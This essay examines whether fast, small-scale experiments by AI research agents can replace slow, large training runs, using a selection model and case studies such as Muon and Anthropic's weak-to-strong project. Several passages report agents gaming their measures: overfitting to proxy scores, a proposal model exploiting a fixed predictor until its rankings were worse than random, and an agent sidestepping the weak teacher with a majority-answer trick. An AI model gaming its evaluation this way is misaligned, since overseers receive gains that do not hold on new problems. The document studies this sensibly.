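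Threshold effects are the hardest to catch, because a small model's result may be accurate for its own size. Researchers can still test for some failures at small scale. Halving a model's width while keeping all its layers cuts the parameters in those layers to about a quarter, so a deep but narrow model is a relatively quick test for amplification. In 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues showed that raising the learning rate can make some instabilities of large models appear in small ones. Such tests work best when researchers already know what kind of failure to look for, and may miss new kinds or failures that require both great width and great depth.

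Most published comparisons stop far below frontier scale. Zhao and colleagues compared 3-billion-parameter models that had used about 4 × 10^20 operations. Motif 3 used about 10^24, roughly 2,400 times as many, and its developers found a problem that the design's creators had not reported at 27 billion parameters.

Companies could fill this gap but rarely publish their failures. DeepSeek and Motif Technologies described theirs while presenting a solution. Outsiders will probably never hear of an idea that a company dropped because it failed in a large run and nobody found a solution, or of a good idea that a company rejected after a small test. The published cases therefore show how small experiments can mislead, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

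## Does faster iteration on small experiments make up for slow large ones?

Many quick small experiments can make up for a few slow large ones if they predict the large runs' results well enough. The predictions don't have to be very accurate, because a laboratory can run so many more small experiments. But using a better small experiment helps more than repeating a poor one, and agents can make a good one less predictive by optimizing its score too hard. The most promising ideas also still need at least one slow, large run.

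### A thousand small tests or five large ones

A hypothetical laboratory has a large pool of untested ideas. An idea's true value is the improvement it would bring at full scale, and these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The laboratory can do either five large runs, which measure true value perfectly, or 1,000 small ones, which measure it imperfectly. The correlation between an idea's result in a small run and its true value is ρ, which is 0 if small runs are useless and 1 if they are perfect. This example is an illustration and is not fitted to data.

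If the laboratory tests N ideas and picks the one with the best result, that idea's average value is

ρ × E(N)

standard deviations above the average idea. E(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The five large runs therefore find an idea worth 1.16 on average. The table shows the value of the idea that small runs find:

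| ρ | Best of 100 small runs | Best of 1,000 small runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 small runs find a better idea than the large runs do. Theirs is worth 1.62, which is better than about 95% of the pool, while the large runs' is worth 1.16, which is better than about 88%. The small runs do worse than the large ones with ρ = 0.3 and break even at about 0.36, where using a small run to choose between two random ideas would give the better one only 62% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues used small models to choose between pairs of datasets and were right about 80% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8. But some of their datasets were much better than others, and a company that has already found the obvious improvements usually has to choose between closer alternatives.

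Each small run here uses at most 1/200 of the compute of a large one. If compute grows with the square of model size, the small models are about 1/14 the size of the large ones. Even smaller models would allow more small runs but would probably also lower ρ.

Extra tests soon add very little. With ρ = 0.5, the thousandth test raises the expected value by less than 0.0002. At 1,000 tests, improving the small experiment so that ρ rises to 0.6 adds 0.32. The laboratory would need nearly 12,000 tests to gain as much with ρ still at 0.5. Progress slowed similarly when Ning and colleagues had agents compete at Parameter Golf. The first 200 trials achieved a 0.73% improvement, and another 700 raised it only to 0.81%. The gain grew by 11% with 4.5 times as many trials, while the formula predicts 17%. The formula applies only loosely because the agents built on earlier results instead of drawing ideas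 at random.

### Sending the best ideas to larger runs

A laboratory can also use small runs to choose which ideas to test in large ones. Karpathy, who created autoresearch, expects all the leading AI companies to have many agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales" (Kahn, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, 2026).

Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 small tests, gives the best five ideas a large run each, and keeps the winner:

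| Plan | Value if ρ = 0.3 | Value if ρ = 0.5 | Value if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs of five random ideas | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000 small runs only | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 1,000 small runs, then large runs of the best five | 1.97 | 2.45 | 3.04 |

Small runs can help choose finalists for large runs even when they are a poor proxy. With ρ = 0.3, small runs alone do worse than large runs alone, but using small runs to choose the five finalists raises the result from 1.16 to 1.97. With ρ = 0.5, going from five large runs to 20 adds about 0.4 to the value of the final choice, about the same as going from 100 small runs to 1,000.

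The large runs matter because small ones are a poor guide to which finalist is best. If ρ is 0.5 across the whole pool, the correlation among the top half-percent of small-run results is only about 0.17. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested seven recipes for selecting training data, found by experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on a model with 7 billion. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.88 for all seven recipes but only 0.39 for the five that did best on the small model. Two of those five were almost six points apart on the small model and less than 0.2 points apart on the larger one. Seven recipes are too few for a precise estimate, but the small-model scores were clearly enough to pick out the two worst recipes and much less useful for ranking the rest.

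This second stage also accounts for much of the wait. If a small run takes ten minutes, eight machines can finish 1,000 of them in about 21 hours. If a large run takes a week and all five run in parallel, the whole round takes just under eight days. Making the small runs ten times faster would save 19 hours, which would make the round only 1.1 times faster. Adding a day-long run between the two stages would weed out more bad ideas but lengthen the round by a day.

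Researchers can save large runs by testing several changes together. If the combination works, they can move on without knowing how much each change contributed. If it does worse than expected because one of 20 changes is harmful, they could find that change by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates, but this might take five large runs in a row. Testing each change separately would take 20 runs, but they could all run at the same time.

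### Muon and other ideas that moved to larger models

The optimizer Muon is the clearest case of an idea that went from quick experiments to some of the largest models. It set a NanoGPT speedrun record in October 2024 by training the 124-million-parameter model in about 25 minutes. It also sped up training in tests at 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. By July 2025, the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI had released Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both trained with Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which around 32 billion are active for each token.

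The large models used modified versions of the speedrun's Muon. Moonshot AI added weight decay, adjusted the size of the updates for different parts of the model, and limited attention scores that had begun to grow out of control. *Scaling Is Not Plug-and-Play*, a forum post about Muon, describes failures that do not show up in small networks, including updates that shrink until the model almost stops learning. Muon also requires more calculation per step than AdamW, so it needs efficient code to save time on a large cluster. According to *Advancing Emerging Optimizers for Accelerated LLM Training with NVIDIA Megatron*, NVIDIA has brought Muon's training speed on large models close to AdamW's.

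Muon shows that an idea found with a 25-minute experiment can matter at a trillion parameters. People remember Muon because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. Nine months also passed between the record and the first of these models, although much of that time went into other work on the models.

Autoresearch has had a smaller success of this kind. Over two days, Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments on a model with 12 layers and found 20 changes that helped. He applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers, and it trained 11% faster, an average of about half a percent per change. The changes still helped as a group at twice the depth, though some may have done nothing or even harm. Kahn describes the second model as still fairly small, so the test is weak evidence about frontier scale.

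A larger project at Anthropic had less success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one. They scored each method from 0, if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as it would with correct answers. They chose models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters so that each training run would take less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

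The agents had developed their methods on chat data. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system. The score rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own judgements well enough, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. A single failed transfer could have many causes, but they also observe that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they worked with.

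Settings can even change from helpful to harmful. Safdar and Saadeldin moved their agent from a model with 5.8 million parameters that recognised 10 kinds of image to one with 22 million that recognised 100. The table shows how three common training techniques affected accuracy, in percentage points:

| Technique | Smaller model, 10 classes | Larger model, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (blending pairs of training images) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
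| Label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain answers) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path (randomly skipping parts of the model) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

The agent had turned all three off for the smaller model and carried those choices over. It re-tested them only after a person told it to retune at the new scale, and needed several experiments to recover. The size and the dataset changed together, so the results do not show which caused the problem. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest labelling every finding with the conditions in which it held, and automatically re-testing the most important ones when those conditions change. Automatic re-testing is more reliable than relying on an agent to remember, but it adds slow experiments at each new size.

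### Overfitting to the proxy

The correlation ρ can also fall during a search. A small run's score depends on both the idea's real value and chance features of the test, such as which questions it contains. An agent that keeps every change that raises the score will overfit to the proxy, accumulating changes that only suit the test along with real improvements.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the resulting loss an "overfitting tax". It grows with the number of candidates, just as extra attempts at the speedrun give an agent more chances of a lucky result. In the simple model with ρ = 0.5, the best of five small runs looks 0.58 standard deviations better than it really is, and the best of 1,000 looks 1.62 better. The best of 1,000 is still a better idea than the best of five, but a laboratory that believed its small-run score would expect twice the benefit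 it would get.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, checked for overfitting in a search by AI agents. In one task, the agents chose 384 of 3,840 worked solutions to train a 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics. The agents could see the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, but not on the 2025 AIME. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was right.

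In the later part of the search, the average score on the 2024 problems rose from 47.8% to 54.4%, while the score on the 2025 problems fell from its peak of 46.7% to 41.1%. That was still well above the 33.3% that randomly chosen solutions achieved, so the search helped overall, but its last improvements probably did not carry over to new problems. Each search had a budget of only 15 experiments, so overfitting may not require thousands of tests.

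The sample is small, however. Each year's test has 30 problems and the scores are averages over three searches, so the fall from the peak is a drop from 42 problems solved out of 90 to 37. The peak of a noisy curve is also likely to be a lucky point, so some decline from it is normal. Ding and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with overfitting.

They also compared searches of about five experiments with searches of 15. Tripling the number of experiments raised the final score on the 2025 problems from 40.0% to 41.1%, or one more solved problem out of 90. Faster iteration would have brought little benefit on this task, even though waiting for and running experiments took up 57% to 69% of the time per idea across their tasks.

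If overfitting lowers ρ enough, more tests make the final choice worse. With ρ = 0.5, a laboratory that does 100 small runs finds an idea worth 1.25. If doing another 900 lowers ρ below 0.39, the laboratory would have done better to stop at 100.

Correlation can fall much further when the proxy is a model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trained a language model to propose better experiments. To save time, a second model predicted the gain from each proposal using records of past experiments. When the predictor stayed fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than random, because the first model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. Running some of the new proposals and updating the predictor with the results largely prevented this. Even the fastest proxy therefore needed regular, slower experiments to stay accurate.

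Ordinary machine learning research suffers less from overfitting than theory suggests it could. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximize their score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their score was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. The paper argues that ordinary research usually avoids this because a researcher can describe most useful discoveries in a few words, while a method that exploits quirks of the validation data needs far more detail. A laboratory can therefore check a method by giving a short description of it to a second agent that has never seen the validation data. If the second agent can't reproduce the gain, the gain may not be real.

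Fresh questions are not always enough, because they may share the original test's flaws. In the weak-to-strong project, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak teacher. This works just as well on new problems from the same source. Limiting how often agents could check their scores prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten checks over hundreds of hours of work, and a limit that strict removes most of the advantage of quick feedback.

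*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents that kept what they had learned from earlier tasks with agents that started afresh. Experience sped up the search for good solutions more consistently than it improved the final ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 7.6 points higher with experience, but four other models changed by less than a point in either direction. One reason is that an agent may choose an overfitted candidate over a better one it has already produced. Another is that the agents without experience often caught up before time ran out.

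### A thousand tests of how many ideas?

The simple model also assumes that 1,000 tests cover 1,000 unrelated ideas. If they are ten slight variations on each of 100 ideas, the laboratory gains little more than it would from 100 tests, and with ρ = 0.5 the expected value falls from 1.62 towards 1.25.

AI agents often repeat themselves like this. Zhou and colleagues found that four copies of the same model settled on one training recipe early and tested few alternatives. They say that once routine work is automated, the clearest remaining limit is the small number of different ideas. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version of the speedrun that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. OpenAI's Codex worked without stopping but could spend hours adjusting the same few hyperparameters.

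People can partly correct this by giving agents different starting points. Each of the nine Claude agents in the weak-to-strong project received a vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly converged on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents without suggestions scored almost three times the human result, which would be a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for those with them. The nine short prompts thus raised the score substantially and took almost no time or compute.

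### Will research move towards small experiments?

Anthropic argues that a large number of ideas could make up for a lack of "research taste", the intuition for which ideas will work. If agents can run many experiments very cheaply, they may stumble on what an excellent researcher would have chosen, or succeed with ideas the researcher would have dismissed. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the agents' successful approaches to fail. Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents can improve any measure that is reasonably quick to evaluate or has a quick proxy, such as training a smaller network.

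The simple model partly supports this view, since even a mediocre proxy can be more useful than a few perfect tests. Cheap labour also makes better proxies practical, because agents can do the hands-on work needed to establish a reliable scaling law. But Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gain from running smaller experiments at a factor of only 1.2 to 2.

The opposing view is that the most valuable ideas can be recognised only in large experiments. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests thinking of ideas as grouped into pools, with new pools becoming available as compute grows. A good new idea may not beat a well-tuned older method in a small run, but in a large enough run its advantage may be so big that even a clumsy version wins. Large experiments would then also require less research taste, because good ideas would be easier to recognise.

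In the simple model, this means ρ may be reasonably high for ordinary ideas but close to zero for the few that matter most. Researchers running a thousand small tests would then find many modest improvements but miss an advance as important as the transformer. Forethought also gives an example where ρ could be negative, citing a study which found that filtering training data helps at low compute but does harm when compute is high enough.

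Forethought's own figures show that small experiments would reveal some improvements. The gain of more than 20,000-fold that Gundlach and colleagues report applies at the compute of the largest models. At a fixed 10^18 operations, the gain is still 155-fold, about half of the total in doublings. An H100 running at a tenth of its full speed can perform that many operations in under three hours. But nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so it is weak evidence about whether other important ideas are visible in small runs.

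Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is harder to study with small experiments. Forethought thinks this method has probably caused the largest single jump in AI performance in recent years. A model too small to solve any of the problems would learn nothing, so the method would look worthless however many tests AI agents ran on models of that size. Forethought calls the evidence that the method depends on scale suggestive but not conclusive.

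AI companies could estimate how many good ideas they miss by occasionally picking a random idea that did badly in small runs and testing it in a large one. If they test only the ideas that did well in small runs, they will learn which of those fail at large scale, but not which of the rejected ideas would have worked. Each of these extra tests would use compute that could have gone to a more promising idea, and would take as long as any other large run.
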